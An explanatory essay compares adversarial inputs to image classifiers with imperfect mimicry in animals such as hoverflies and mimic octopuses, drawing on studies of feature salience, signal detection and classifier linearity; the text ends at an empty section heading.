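# Adversarial inputs that match only the features a classifier weights

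## What does it mean to match only the features a classifier weights?

A classifier is anything that sorts inputs into classes, such as a program that labels photographs or a bird that eats one insect and leaves another alone. Because a classifier responds strongly to some properties of an input and hardly at all to others, it can assign an input to a class even when the input lacks much of what the real members have. The mimic octopus, for example, can display the bands of a venomous sea snake when attacked. *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (Casper, Nadeau and colleagues, 2021) reports in an appendix that a ResNet50, a widely used neural network for classifying images, labelled a photograph of the octopus as a sea snake, and describes the animal as copying the snake's patterning but not its shape.

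The photograph came from Norman, Finn and Tregenza (2001), *Dynamic mimicry in an Indo-Malayan octopus*. Given their observations, "not its shape" is a little too strong. They watched nine of the animals off Sulawesi and Bali. On four occasions, when small territorial damselfish attacked, an octopus put six arms down a hole and raised the other two in opposite directions, banded, curled and undulating. Two thin arms in that position have an outline somewhat like a snake's. Norman and colleagues thought movement was the most convincing part of the octopus's displays, but a still picture doesn't show it. One photograph with one label therefore can't establish whether the bands alone were enough for the network.

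It is also unclear what the damselfish see. Sea snakes prey on them, which fits the idea of a disguise, but Norman and colleagues concede that human judgments of mimicry are subjective. *The evolution of conspicuous facultative mimicry in octopuses* (Huffard, Saarman and colleagues, 2010) describes possible "imperfect (low-fidelity) mimicry" and adds that nobody knows whether the octopus is toxic. If it is, the bold pattern may be an honest warning.

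Biologists call the imitated animal the "model", but in machine learning that word means the classifier, so "target" is a safer name for what an input passes for. The receiver is whatever does the classifying, whether a fish, a person or a network. According to *Aggressive mimicry in a coral reef fish*, the receiver's perception of the mimic and target shapes the mimic's signal, rather than the similarity between the two as such.

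### A wasp classifier with four cues

A made-up example shows how far likeness and acceptance can separate. Suppose a program has to decide whether an object is a wasp, and measures its colour, size, shape and pattern. Each measurement is a feature, meaning a number that the classifier computes from its input. It takes the value 1 when the object matches a typical wasp in that respect and 0 when it does not match at all. The program multiplies each feature by a weight, which fixes how much that feature counts, then adds up the results and subtracts 4. The outcome is the score:

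score = 4 × colour + 2 × size + 0.5 × shape + 0.5 × pattern − 4

A score can be any number, so the program converts it into a probability with the logistic function, in which e is the constant 2.718…:

confidence = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

The classifier's confidence is the probability that it assigns to the class. A score of 0 gives a confidence of 0.5, and every further point multiplies the odds of "wasp" by about 2.7. If the program accepts an object as a wasp whenever the confidence exceeds 0.5, subtracting 4 means that the weighted features must add up to more than 4.

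| What the object has | Wasp properties present | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour, size, shape, pattern | 4 of 4 | 3 | 0.95 |
| Colour, size | 2 of 4 | 2 | 0.88 |
| Size, shape, pattern | 3 of 4 | −1 | 0.27 |
| Shape, pattern | 2 of 4 | −3 | 0.05 |
| Colour at 1.5, nothing else | 1 of 4, exaggerated | 2 | 0.88 |

The program rejects the object with a wasp's size, shape and pattern, even though it has three of the four properties. It accepts the object with only a wasp's colour and size, with a confidence not far below that for a real wasp. The weights reverse the ranking that a simple count of matching properties would give. Without colour, the remaining features add up to 3 at most, which is never enough to pass. Once colour and size match, a perfect wasp shape would raise the confidence only from 0.88 to 0.92, so an imitator has little to gain from it. *Mimicry in motion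 and morphology* similarly argues that an animal's resemblance need only be good enough to fool the receiver. Hoverflies, which are harmless and often only loosely wasp-like, may be protected because predators give little weight to the features they match poorly.

The weights in the wasp program are invented, but their order reflects an experiment described in *A framework for understanding post-detection deception in predator–prey interactions*, in which blue tits relied heavily on the colour of artificial prey and less on its pattern and shape. A cue is a property that can sway a receiver's decision, and its salience is how strongly it does so compared with the other cues present. The weights represent salience.

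In the last row of the table, an object 1.5 times as yellow as a wasp gains 6 points from colour alone, because nothing in the sum caps a feature at the value that real wasps have. At 1.75 times the normal colour, the object would tie with a complete wasp. At twice the normal colour, a shapeless yellow blob would be classified as a wasp with a confidence of 0.98, higher than the confidence for a complete wasp.

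### How a deep network differs

ResNet50 ends in a similar weighted sum, but it starts from the raw colour values of the pixels. About fifty layers of arithmetic turn these values into features, with each layer combining the results of the one before. The network learns the features during training, so no programmer picks them. It processes more than a million labelled photographs from a collection called ImageNet, while an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the weights to raise the confidence in the correct labels. Anything that helps to separate the classes in those photographs can become a feature, whether or not people have a word for it. The last layer uses 2,048 features, and each class has its own weight for every one.

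In the wasp program, colour adds 4 points whatever other features the object has, but in a deep network the effect of one feature can also depend on which others are present. Casper and colleagues took a photograph of a bee, which the network labelled "bee" with 55% confidence, and pasted a picture of a traffic light into it. The network then labelled it "fly" with 97% confidence. Yet when they generated images to raise the "fly" score alone, they found little in them that looked like a traffic light. The traffic light seems to count towards "fly" mainly when much of the picture already suggests an insect. If so, no single weight for "traffic light" would hold from picture to picture.

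When there are many classes, the network calculates its confidence in each one by raising e to the power of that class's score and dividing by the total for all classes, so the confidences add up to 1. Some class must rank first, even when none fits. The standard ImageNet list has 1,000 classes, and the copy on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, includes "sea snake" as number 65 but no octopus. A ResNet50 with those labels could not have identified the octopus correctly. It ranked "sea snake" above the other sea creatures on the list, including jellyfish, lionfish and chambered nautilus (a relative of the octopus). This is evidence that the bands or the arms affected the result, but not that the network would have ranked "sea snake" above "octopus" if the list had included both.

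Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, note that neural networks often assign inputs from outside the list of known classes to one of those classes with great confidence. To test methods for catching these errors, they assembled 5,879 images in 64 classes, including two species of octopus, and checked each image by eye to make sure it contained nothing from the 1,000 labels. High confidence means that the network scored one class far above the others on its list, but the input may still be a poor example of that class or not belong to it at all.

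### Three ways to pass for the target

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has made or chosen so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as the bee with the traffic light. When such an input works without having all of the target's properties, there are three cases to distinguish, depending on what it has instead.

In case (a), shared properties, the input has some of the target's properties. The octopus with bands like a sea snake's is one example, and the object with a wasp's colour and size is another. Shared properties can be hard to spot. Casper and colleagues, who make adversarial images by steering an image generator, produced a small patch that pushed the network's classification towards "pufferfish" when pasted into other pictures. Seen by itself, the patch clearly looked like a crane to them, and the network also classified it as one. On closer inspection, its colouring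 and patterning resembled a pufferfish's, and they suspect that shrinking the patch hid its crane-like features but kept the pufferfish-like ones.

In case (b), spurious cues, the input has a feature that accompanies the target class in the training data but isn't part of what makes something a member of that class. Suppose that most of the training pictures of wasps also showed rotting fruit, and that the program had therefore learned a fifth feature, fruit, with a weight of 2. A yellow ball beside a rotten plum would then score 4 + 2 − 4 = 2. Casper and colleagues found that a real network associated a particular type of skin with the class "bikini". Skin surrounds a bikini in photographs but isn't part of the garment. They also found that barber-pole stripes counted towards "barbershop", which they regard as a desirable association. The pole arguably accompanies the shop as much as it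 forms part of it, so the line between a real property and a spurious cue depends on what people take the class to mean, and nothing inside the network marks that line.

In case (c), unnatural patterns, the input has something that no natural example of the target has. In the wasp program, this is colour at 1.5. For image classifiers, the usual example is a patch whose pixels a computer has adjusted, step by step, until the patch pushes the network towards a chosen class. Casper and colleagues show a patch that makes a network classify bees as flies. It is a fine, busy texture with no recognisable object in it.

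Another of their results suggests that resembling the target may matter little. When they shrank real photographs of the target class to the size of a patch, a sixteenth of the image, and pasted them into other pictures, the average confidence in the target was only 0.0024. Patches made for the purpose did far better. The best ten out of 100, printed and photographed next to everyday objects such as a banana and a toaster, averaged 0.31. Those ten came from the image generator and contain recognisable things, so they are not purely unnatural patterns, and patches built from pixels alone were the weakest they tested.

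An input can fit more than one of these cases, and some inputs are hard to place. The traffic light is a natural object, but whether it is also a spurious cue for "fly" depends on whether the training pictures of flies contain something like a row of coloured discs. The classifier's confidence doesn't help to tell the cases apart. In the wasp program, colour with size, colour with fruit and exaggerated colour all score exactly 2 and get a confidence of 0.88.

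### Which of these is mimicry?

Under biologists' definitions, no input made for a network is strictly mimicry. *When is resemblance mimicry?* (2019) reserves the word for an organism that gains an adaptive benefit from the association a receiver already has with the target. *Mimicry for all modalities* does not require deception or misidentification, but it still requires a selective benefit. A printed patch cannot gain one because it does not reproduce, and an octopus's survival does not depend on how a ResNet50 classifies it. Without the benefit requirement, both definitions still require the receiver to respond to a likeness to a particular target.

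Shared properties pass that test, but unnatural patterns mostly seem to fail it. *Do carnivorous plants exploit prey perceptual bias?* (Tagawa, Watanabe and colleagues, 2026) examines a sundew whose sticky leaves are bright yellow-green. Many sap-sucking insects find plants by how much more the light excites their green receptors than their blue ones. Yellow produces a bigger difference than green leaves do, which makes it what biologists call a "supernormal" version of foliage. The researchers set out sticky cards in several colours, and the yellow ones caught the most of these insects. The insects have this bias whether or not the yellow thing resembles any particular plant, and exploiting it does not by itself count as mimicry.

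Tagawa and colleagues also describe how to distinguish mimicry from exploitation of a bias. The trap is a mimic if the insects' response depends on how closely it resembles a specific food plant, and it exploits a bias if they come to anything with a high ratio of green to blue. They did not run that comparison, so they do not rule out mimicry in the sundew. The same test could be applied to a classifier by varying how closely a patch resembles real flies and checking whether the confidence in "fly" rises with the resemblance.

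Calling spurious cues mimicry stretches the word a long way. A patch of skin does not look like a bikini to anyone, and the error arises because skin happened to accompany bikinis in the training photographs. One can argue that this is mimicry from the receiver's side, since the network learned about bikinis only from photographs that also showed skin. The target would then be the typical picture, which the input does resemble. Still, it seems better to keep "mimicry" for shared properties, and to say that the other two exploit an association or a bias.

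### The nearly invisible change

The adversarial examples that made the subject famous fit none of the three cases. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes the standard one, in which researchers altered a photograph of a panda by adding pixel noise too faint for people to detect. The classifier labelled the altered picture a gibbon with 99.3% confidence, although it had labelled the noise alone a nematode worm, with low confidence.

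Small changes to many pixels can add up to a large change in a classifier's score. Suppose a classifier sums 10,000 pixel features, each with a weight of either 0.01 or −0.01. Raising the pixels with positive weights by 0.05 and lowering those with negative weights by 0.05 raises the score by 10,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 5 points. That is enough to move the score from −3 to 2, and the confidence from 0.05 to 0.88.

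The altered panda picture still has everything that makes it a picture of a panda, and it has gained nothing that a person would recognise as belonging to a gibbon. By contrast, an octopus's bands, a stretch of skin or a garish patch are visible, so a person can at least point to what may have influenced the receiver. Casper and colleagues object to invisible changes because such changes look like noise and rarely teach anyone much about the network.

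The usual defence is adversarial training, which trains the classifier on adversarial examples with their correct labels. A classifier is called robust if its answers mostly stay the same under small worst-case changes. Adversarial training can also work on visible changes. For five pairs of similar classes, such as lion and tiger, Casper and colleagues trained their network on a mixture of clean and attacked images, and its accuracy in telling the two classes apart rose by an average of 42 percentage points. However, the protection covers the kind of attack used in training and may not extend to others, so a network trained against faint noise may still mistake a bee beside a traffic light for a fly.

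## Why do imperfect mimics fool some animals and not others?

In Batesian mimicry, a harmless animal gains protection by resembling a defended one. Many hoverflies have a wasp's yellow and black but not its narrow waist, long antennae or way of flying. Chittka and Osorio (2007), in *Cognitive Dimensions of Predator Responses to Imperfect Mimicry*, picture one species whose stripes run lengthwise, unlike a typical wasp's. If a closer likeness always brings more protection, natural selection should keep improving the mimic until predators can't tell it from the defended animal. Kikuchi and Pfennig (2013), in *Imperfect Mimicry and the Limits of Natural Selection*, regard the many imprecise mimics in nature as a challenge to mimicry theory.

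Imperfect mimics can fool predators. Chittka and Osorio describe how, in 1935, Mostler offered bumblebees, honeybees, wasps and their mimics to inexperienced birds reared in a laboratory. The birds eagerly attacked all of them at first but then learned to reject them, and after encountering a wasp they also avoided fairly crude mimics. According to Chittka and Osorio, inborn aversions to stripes exist but are typically weak, and learning easily overrides them. Whether an imperfect mimic fools a predator therefore depends mostly on what the predator has learned and how it acts on that learning.

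### When an attack is worth the risk

A bird may notice that an insect looks slightly different from a wasp and still leave it alone. Wasps and hoverflies both vary in appearance, so the insect could be either, and a sting harms the bird more than a missed meal does. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed for decisions under this kind of uncertainty, gives the rule with the best average result.

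Sherratt and O'Neill (2023), in *Signal detection models as contextual bandits*, set out the payoffs. Attacking a mimic brings a benefit b, attacking a target brings a cost c, and leaving the insect alone brings nothing. If p is the probability that the insect is a mimic, an attack pays on average when

p × b > (1 − p) × c

In other words, the odds of a mimic, p / (1 − p), must exceed c / b. Those odds depend on how common mimics and targets are, and on how often each of them looks like the insect in front of the bird. Moving the numbers of insects to the right-hand side gives the rule in its usual form, which is to attack only if

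L > (c × number of targets) / (b × number of mimics)

L is the likelihood ratio. It measures how many times more likely this appearance is to come from a mimic than from a target.

Suppose that mimics and targets are equally common and that a sting costs four times what a meal is worth. The right-hand side is then 4. Suppose also that appearance varies along a single scale, and that it follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, with the same spread in both kinds of insect. Put the average target at 0 and the average mimic at d, measured in standard deviations, the usual unit of spread. For an insect at point x, L equals e^(d × x − d²/2), and it reaches 4 at

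x = d/2 + 1.386/d

where 1.386 is the natural logarithm of 4. For mimics one standard deviation from the target, this threshold lies at 1.89, well beyond the average mimic. Only the 19% of mimics that look least like wasps cross it. For mimics three standard deviations away, the threshold is 1.96, far short of the average mimic, and the bird attacks 85% of them.

| Distance of mimics from targets | Mimics recognised if both errors cost the same | Mimics attacked if a sting costs 4 meals | Targets attacked by mistake |
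|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 69% | 19% | 3.0% |
| 2 standard deviations | 84% | 62% | 4.5% |
| 3 standard deviations | 93% | 85% | 2.5% |

The second column describes an observer who sees exactly what the bird sees but considers both mistakes equally bad, and so puts the threshold halfway between the two averages. When the averages are one standard deviation apart, this observer recognises 69% of the mimics but the bird attacks only 19%, so the bird leaves alone many mimics that the observer would recognise from the same information.

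A more harmful sting protects worse mimics. If a sting harmed the bird as much as missing 40 meals instead of 4, the bird would attack about 20% of mimics two standard deviations away, roughly the rate for mimics half as far away when the sting is less harmful. It would attack fewer than one in 1,000 of those at one standard deviation, so a closer likeness would give them almost no further protection. Sherratt (2002), in *The evolution of imperfect mimicry*, found the same levelling-off with a signal detection calculation. Beyond a certain likeness, there is little or no selection for a better copy if the animal being copied is very harmful to attack, or if the mimic is rare or provides little food.

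Birds seem to behave roughly this way. *The Evolution of Imperfect Mimicry* (Gilbert, 2005) describes an experiment in which birds ate mealworms that researchers had altered to serve as targets, making them taste either very bad or slightly bad. When the targets tasted very bad, the birds didn't discriminate, however common or rare the mimics were, and poor mimics benefited. When the targets tasted only slightly bad, the birds discriminated if targets were common but not if they were rare. In *Model aversiveness and the evolution of imperfect Batesian mimics*, Pike and Burman (2023) tested people, who got either a mild electric shock or a harmless vibration when they mistook a target for a mimic. The results fitted the prediction that harsher penalties for mistakes protect poorer copies.

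The rule assumes that the receiver already knows how mimics and targets vary. Sherratt and O'Neill gave 36 volunteers 50 grey circles each to accept or reject. Accepting a circle won or lost a point, and its shade was a clue to which. The volunteers' choices fitted better with a rule in which the chance of accepting a circle rises smoothly with its expected payoff than with one in which they knew the right threshold from the start. They had to estimate the payoff from the circles they had accepted so far.

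The volunteers learned nothing from rejecting a circle, and predators likewise learn nothing from avoiding an animal. *Mimicry in motion and morphology* examines the consequences using 160 walking paths of ants, ant mimics and other small arthropods. A statistical classifier trained on all three groups recognised 74% of the mimics' paths as prey. A classifier trained without mimics, like a predator that avoids everything risky, recognised only 56%. For body outlines seen from above, the drop was smaller, from 99% to 85%. But the classifier trained on mimics also mistook 47% of the ants' paths for prey, compared with 3% for the other classifier, so a predator that learned about mimics might attack many more ants.

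In simulations where predators learned as they hunted, they came to attack more than 70% of mimics when mimics made up a third of all prey, but 58% when they made up only 5%. So rare mimics have two advantages. A well-informed predator that follows the rule is more careful when mimics are scarce, and a predator that seldom meets mimics may never become well informed.

### Hurry and rough categories

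Time pressure may also help imperfect mimics. Bees, mice and people discriminate better when they take longer, but a bird that stops to inspect a hoverfly may lose it. Chittka and Osorio suggest that even an inaccurate mimic could escape during the delay, and that a bird in a hurry might do best to skip anything resembling a wasp. They propose a test with three kinds of prey: red and unpalatable, red-orange and palatable, and blue and palatable. A bird with plenty of time should eat both palatable kinds, while a hurried bird should eat only the blue, even though this halves its intake. When they wrote, nobody had the data from birds to test this.

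*Mimicry in motion and morphology* reports no sign that the poorest ant mimics walk faster or pause less than the good ones. One might expect them to, under the related idea that constant movement prevents predators from getting a good look.

Predators may also sort prey into categories, treating anything with the defining feature as a member. This differs from judging by similarity, where a bird that has learned to avoid red may avoid orange to some extent and yellow less. Pigeons that had learned the shape of a single oak leaf treated a wide range of oak leaves alike but reliably told them from the leaves of other trees. Chittka and Osorio give the example of a furry, roughly striped fly, *Volucella bombylans*. It does not look like any particular central European bumblebee, but a bird that had learned to avoid "furry, round and striped" would leave it alone.

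On this account, two birds of the same species could fall for different mimics because they learned from different prey. A bird stung by several bumblebees of different colours might rely on shape, while one that had met wasps of different shapes might rely on stripes. Chittka and Osorio call this prediction important and untested.

### Cues that overshadow others

The consequences of mistakes and the pressure to decide quickly explain why a predator tolerates differences between a mimic and its target, but not why it tolerates some differences more than others. Kazemi, Gamberale-Stille and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulus salience as an explanation for imperfect mimicry*, propose that when a predator learns to tell good prey from bad, it learns mainly about the most salient cue, which limits what it learns about the others. This effect is called overshadowing. The mimic's less salient cues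 are then under little or no selection to match the target's.

In one experiment, blue tits learned which artificial prey held food. The prey differed in colour, pattern and shape. The birds then avoided mimics that had the colour of the prey without food, even when the pattern and shape were wrong. Mimics that matched only the pattern or only the shape got no protection. The birds could see these features, since they could learn each of the three cues separately, but they learned colour faster.

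But salience isn't fixed for a species. *Multi-trait mimicry and the relative salience of individual traits* describes an experiment in which blue tits learned to avoid prey with one black and one blue part. The researchers coloured the alternatives with food in combinations of green, brown and grey, chosen to make black and blue equally salient for some birds and blue more salient for others. A mimic needed both colours when they were equally salient, but only blue when blue was more salient. How much of the target a mimic must copy therefore depends partly on which alternatives the receiver has had to distinguish from the target.

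Colour again outweighed shape in the study that tested people in the same way. Sherratt, Whissell and colleagues (2015), in *Hierarchical overshadowing of stimuli and its role in mimicry evolution*, found that participants avoided mimics with the right colour and one other correct cue as often as they avoided perfect mimics. But they also avoided many prey that had nothing in common with the target, possibly because these looked unlike the familiar rewarding prey. This makes any such experiment harder to interpret, because some of a mimic's protection may come from not looking like food rather than from resembling the target.

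Great tits also remember colour for weeks. In *I remember you! Multicomponent warning signals and predator memory*, birds that had learned to discriminate prey by colour and pattern together did as well four weeks later with colour alone, while birds given only pattern did worse. *Avoidance of an aposematically coloured butterfly by wild birds*, a study in a tropical forest, likewise found no detectable effect of pattern alone. It also notes that *Heliconius* butterflies copy one another's patterns very precisely, which would be odd if pattern made no difference to the birds that eat them.

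### Printed insects between a fly and a wasp

Most of these experiments used prey that look little like insects, and real insects show only the combinations that evolution has produced. Taylor, Watson and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems in *Mapping the adaptive landscape of Batesian mimicry using 3D-printed stimuli*. They photographed real flies and wasps from 36 angles, built digital copies, used a computer to calculate intermediate forms, and printed these in coloured plastic. A "75% wasp" is three quarters of the way from a particular fly to the common wasp in shape, colour, pattern and size. Tom Sherratt, who was not involved, says in Popular Science's *Flies disguised as wasps can't fool birds* that scientists had discussed these questions a lot but had not tested them very rigorously.

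The first experiment took place in a wood near Cambridge, where wild great tits learned to flip the lids off small dishes. Dishes with a printed fly on the lid held a mealworm, and those with a printed wasp were empty. On the first day the birds showed no preference, and 47% of the first 15 dishes they opened at each feeder had a fly on the lid. This suggests that they started with no useful aversion to wasps, inborn or learned, although it was winter and they had probably not met a wasp for months. By the end of three weeks, the share with flies had risen to 88%.

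Taylor and colleagues then added 11 new forms, each with a mealworm inside. The forms came from three series, each running from a different fly to the common wasp. The first series began with a fly that does not mimic wasps, the second with a hoverfly that is a middling mimic and the third with a hoverfly that is a good one. Two of the new forms were copies of the hoverflies, and the other nine were the 25%, 50% and 75% wasps from each series. The researchers measured protection by the order in which the birds opened the dishes.

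At first the birds went for the least wasp-like forms, and they improved with practice. After about ten days, they opened the true wasps' dishes significantly later than all the others, including those of the 75% wasps, which look more wasp-like to people than any living hoverfly. They also opened the 75% wasps' dishes later than those of forms at 50% or below, so a closer likeness still gave some protection.

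The researchers tested which cues mattered to newly hatched domestic chicks in a laboratory. They made shape, colour, pattern and size each fly-like, intermediate or wasp-like, and printed 31 combinations. They then presented the new combinations one at a time to thirty chicks that had learned to choose flies over wasps. The chicks refused none of them, so the researchers measured how long they hesitated before pecking. The median chick took 0.86 seconds to peck at the fly and 1.28 seconds to peck at the wasp. Chicks hesitated longer the more wasp-like the colour was, and colour appeared in all five of the best-fitting statistical analyses. Size appeared in four, although the wasp and the fly differed by only 2 millimetres. Pattern and shape had weaker effects.

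Another experiment with wild tits tested whether a mimic gains from resembling two targets at once. Gilbert, who co-wrote the 2025 study, had concluded in 2005 that only this theory accounted for all the facts about hoverflies. The birds at three feeders learned to avoid the common wasp, and those at three others learned to avoid a solitary wasp as well. The researchers then offered forms between the two wasps and forms beyond either wasp on the same line. An insect halfway between the wasps is as far from the common wasp as one an equal distance beyond it, but it is much closer to the solitary wasp. The halfway insect should therefore have done better if likeness to both helped, but it did not, and protection depended on the distance to the nearest target.

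Taylor and colleagues list several limits. Plastic insects have opaque wings and don't move, smell or buzz. The tits could tell printed flies from dead real ones, though they applied what they had learned to real insects. A bird that opened a wasp's dish lost only a little time, because a more painful penalty would have been unethical and impractical. The chick results apply only to birds that passed the training, and 12 failed. The birds at the two-wasp feeders could meet both wasps. A mimic between two targets might still benefit where some predators know only one target and others know only the other.

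### Fine discrimination and salient cues

The great tit results are compatible with the salience explanation, even though the birds could pick out a 75% wasp. All four properties changed together in that experiment, so a bird could have relied on colour alone. Only the chick experiment separated the cues, and colour ranked first, as Kazemi and colleagues would predict. The results for size are harder to reconcile with the explanation, because Kazemi and colleagues did not test size.

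The two experiments also tested the birds at different stages of learning. A chick saw at most 16 of the new insects over four days, whereas the great tits had five weeks to practise and got a mealworm for every mimic they found. Overshadowing concerns learning, and a bird with a reason to keep learning may begin to use cues it first neglected. Taylor and colleagues note that predators may turn to other cues once a mimic closely matches the most salient one. If they do, overshadowing is a better explanation for why some of a mimic's features are less accurate than others than for why the mimic stops improving.

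Birds' attention to colour also can't explain why some mimics have poorly matched colours. If birds attend to colour above all, hoverflies should match wasps best in colour, and Taylor and colleagues say that many are very close. But birds could in theory still tell most of them from wasps by colour. The risk of being stung seems a likelier reason why those mimics survive. The wild tits showed how well a bird can discriminate when mistakes do little harm, and the signal-detection rule describes why the same bird might not try when a mistake means a sting.

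### The eye of the beholder

The "eye of the beholder" hypothesis holds that some mimics may look imperfect to people but not to the animals they need to fool. In *Imperfect mimicry: a pigeon's perspective*, Dittrich and colleagues (1993) trained pigeons with pictures of wasps and flies and then showed them hoverflies. The pigeons treated two of the most common hoverfly species as very wasp-like, though people consider them poor copies. Very wasp-like doesn't mean indistinguishable from a wasp, and Taylor and colleagues cite the study among those in which birds consistently told wasps from hoverflies. Viewing angle may also matter. In *How does viewing angle affect the perceived accuracy of Batesian mimicry*, Baker, Taylor and colleagues (2024) point out that people usually see hoverflies from above, while predators may approach from the side or below.

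Taylor and colleagues tested the hypothesis more directly by showing the same printed series to invertebrates. They taught praying mantises, jumping spiders and crab spiders to associate the wasp with a firm prod. The mantises attacked everything, but hesitated about as long before attacking a 50% wasp as a complete one. Crab spiders also seemed to treat the 50% wasp like a wasp, though their results were less clear-cut. Jumping spiders did so only at 75%. They have sharp sight and better colour vision than mantises, which could explain the difference, but so could a different attitude to risk. The samples were also small, with only eight mantises. The comparison with great tits is looser still, because the tits worked for food and were not prodded.

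The cuckoo finch lays its eggs in the nests of other birds, including the tawny-flanked prinia, which throws out eggs it recognises as foreign. All prinia eggs have fine scribbled lines, which cuckoo finch eggs lack. People notice this difference, but prinias apparently don't use it. In *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, Dixit, Choi and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that the difference is real. A statistical classifier assigned 86% of cuckoo finch eggs and 91% of prinia eggs to the right species, and measures that capture such lines contributed most.

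They then painted five scribbles on real cuckoo finch eggs and put them in prinia nests in Zambia. If prinias recognized the eggs by their missing lines, they should have rejected fewer of the painted ones. Prinias rejected 65% of the eggs with scribbles, 57% of those with painted blotches and 62% of those given only water. The difference was not significant, and the results gave no sign that the lines helped. But with between 13 and 17 eggs in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit, and the five scribbles did not connect the other markings as natural ones do.

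Dixit and colleagues suggest that prinias may be unable to see such thin lines, since birds typically need far more contrast than people do. Overshadowing, in which prinias see the scribbles but go by other cues, would produce the same rejection rates. Separating the two explanations would require training prinias with scribbles as the only useful cue, much as Kazemi and colleagues checked that blue tits could learn pattern and shape. Imperfect eggs may also have more than one cause. *Chase-away evolution maintains imperfect mimicry in a brood parasite–host system* (Dixit, Lund and colleagues, 2023) attributes the mismatch to host eggs evolving away from the parasite's eggs.

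### When the copy beats the original

A copy can also draw a stronger response than its target, usually because it exaggerates a cue, as the sundew's yellow leaves do. Such copies are called supernormal stimuli. The best-known example comes from the biologist Niko Tinbergen's work on herring gulls, whose chicks peck at a red spot on a parent's bill to get food. The chicks pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a lifelike model of a gull's head.

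The signal-detection rule gives one reason to expect this. With bell curves of equal spread, L keeps changing in the same direction however extreme the appearance becomes. If mimics are one standard deviation from the target, L is 0.61 for an average wasp and 0.22 for an insect one standard deviation further from the mimics. A bird following the rule should be surer that the exaggerated insect is a wasp than that an ordinary wasp is one, much as the program with four cues was when colour exceeded its normal value. This can happen even if the bird's eyesight is normal, because it has learned in which direction wasps differ from flies but seldom sees real insects that lie further in that direction.

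The printed insects included some exaggerated wasps, which did no better than the real thing. But they exaggerated the differences between two kinds of wasp, not those between a wasp and a fly, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether a wasp made even less like a fly would frighten a bird more.

Experience can change whether an imperfect mimic attracts a bee. *Sensory bias and signal detection trade-offs maintain intersexual floral mimicry* describes a plant whose male flowers reward bees with pollen, while its female flowers offer nothing and imitate the males, imperfectly to human eyes. Bees that had never visited a flower preferred the females, so they could not have learned this preference from the males. After a little experience, they avoided the female flowers.

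## Why does a trained classifier accept an input that is missing most of the target?

An image classifier normally stops learning once its training ends, so it keeps making any mistake that training never penalized, whereas a bee that finds no pollen in a flower learns from the mistake.

### What training punishes

During training, the classifier assigns a confidence to the correct label of each image, and an algorithm turns that confidence into a penalty, known as the loss. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is

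loss = −ln(confidence in the correct label)

where ln is the natural logarithm. A confidence of 1 costs nothing, 0.95 costs 0.05 and 0.5 costs 0.69. Training adjusts the weights to lower the average loss.

For the wasp program with four cues, the adjustment is simple enough to write down. Each picture of a wasp raises the weight of a feature in proportion to

(1 − confidence in "wasp") × feature

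and each picture of anything else lowers it in proportion to the confidence in "wasp" times the feature. The rule takes no account of what the feature is. If rotting fruit separates the wasp pictures from the others as well as a narrow waist does, it gains weight just as fast. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, make the same point about ears and tails, which have no special standing for a classifier over any other equally good predictor.

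Learning one cue can also reduce how much the program learns about another. Each wasp picture increases the weight of shape in proportion to the gap between the program's confidence in "wasp" and 1. That gap is 0.5 when the confidence is 0.5, but only 0.05 once colour and size have raised the confidence to 0.95. The weight of shape then grows more slowly, even if shape would separate the classes just as well. This resembles the overshadowing in blue tits.

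The training loss doesn't require the features to occur together. Training on a yellow, wasp-sized bead labelled "not a wasp" would push the program to learn that colour and size aren't enough. Its confidence of 0.88 in "wasp" would leave 0.12 for the correct label, giving a loss of 2.1, more than 40 times the loss for a complete wasp. But photograph collections contain few such near misses. The walking-path classifier trained without ant mimics missed more of the mimics for the same reason.

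Inputs unlike any training image add nothing to the training loss. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as "cat" and "truck", has 50,000 training images. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers. If each number can take 256 values, the number of possible images is a 1 followed by about 7,400 zeros. The loss depends on only 50,000 of them, and the network's outputs for the rest are a by-product of fitting those.

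### Scores that keep rising

An early account of what that arithmetic does comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. Others had suspected that deep networks were too irregular. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are too linear, because engineers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. If an input has n numbers and the average weight has size m, changing every number by ε in the worst direction moves a linear score by

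ε × m × n

This sum explains how the nearly invisible change to the panda works. Random noise of the same strength mostly cancels out, so it typically moves the score by only ε × m × √n. In the earlier example with 10,000 pixel features, that is about 0.05 points instead of 5.

A linear score also keeps rising outside the range of natural images, as the wasp program's score did for an object that was too yellow. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network that had learned to read handwritten digits. It classified 98% of them as a digit with more than 50% confidence, and its confidence in those answers averaged 93%. Inputs like these, which people don't recognise as anything, are called fooling images. A single-layer classifier accepted 60% of the noise images, so the problem isn't limited to deep networks.

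None of the noise fooled a radial basis function network, which compares the input with a stored template and loses confidence as the input moves away from it in any direction. Excess yellow would therefore lower its confidence in "wasp". The network still misclassified 55% of adversarial digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%. But a real wasp seen from an unusual angle is also far from the template. Goodfellow and colleagues found that these networks generalise poorly, and that the deeper versions that resisted attack couldn't fit their training data. A classifier may therefore need to tolerate some missing properties to recognise varied members of a class.

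Training a classifier to reject strange inputs helps only with the kind it was trained to reject. When Goodfellow and colleagues added noise images to the training data, the network stopped accepting noise and classified ordinary digits as well as before. But changing the noise by one small step in the direction that raised a chosen class's score still fooled it.

Those networks were small by present standards, and the strict form of the linear account has not held up. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that a photograph and its adversarial version did not lie in one region where the network is exactly linear, and that the network's slope changed more often in the adversarial direction than in a random one. Many small contributions could still add up, because a score can keep rising while its slope changes many times.

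The number of pixels seems to affect how easily a classifier can be fooled. On one dataset in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026), the average squared change needed to cause an error fell about fifteenfold as the resolution rose from 64 to 400. The paper does not establish whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks.

### Features that people do not use

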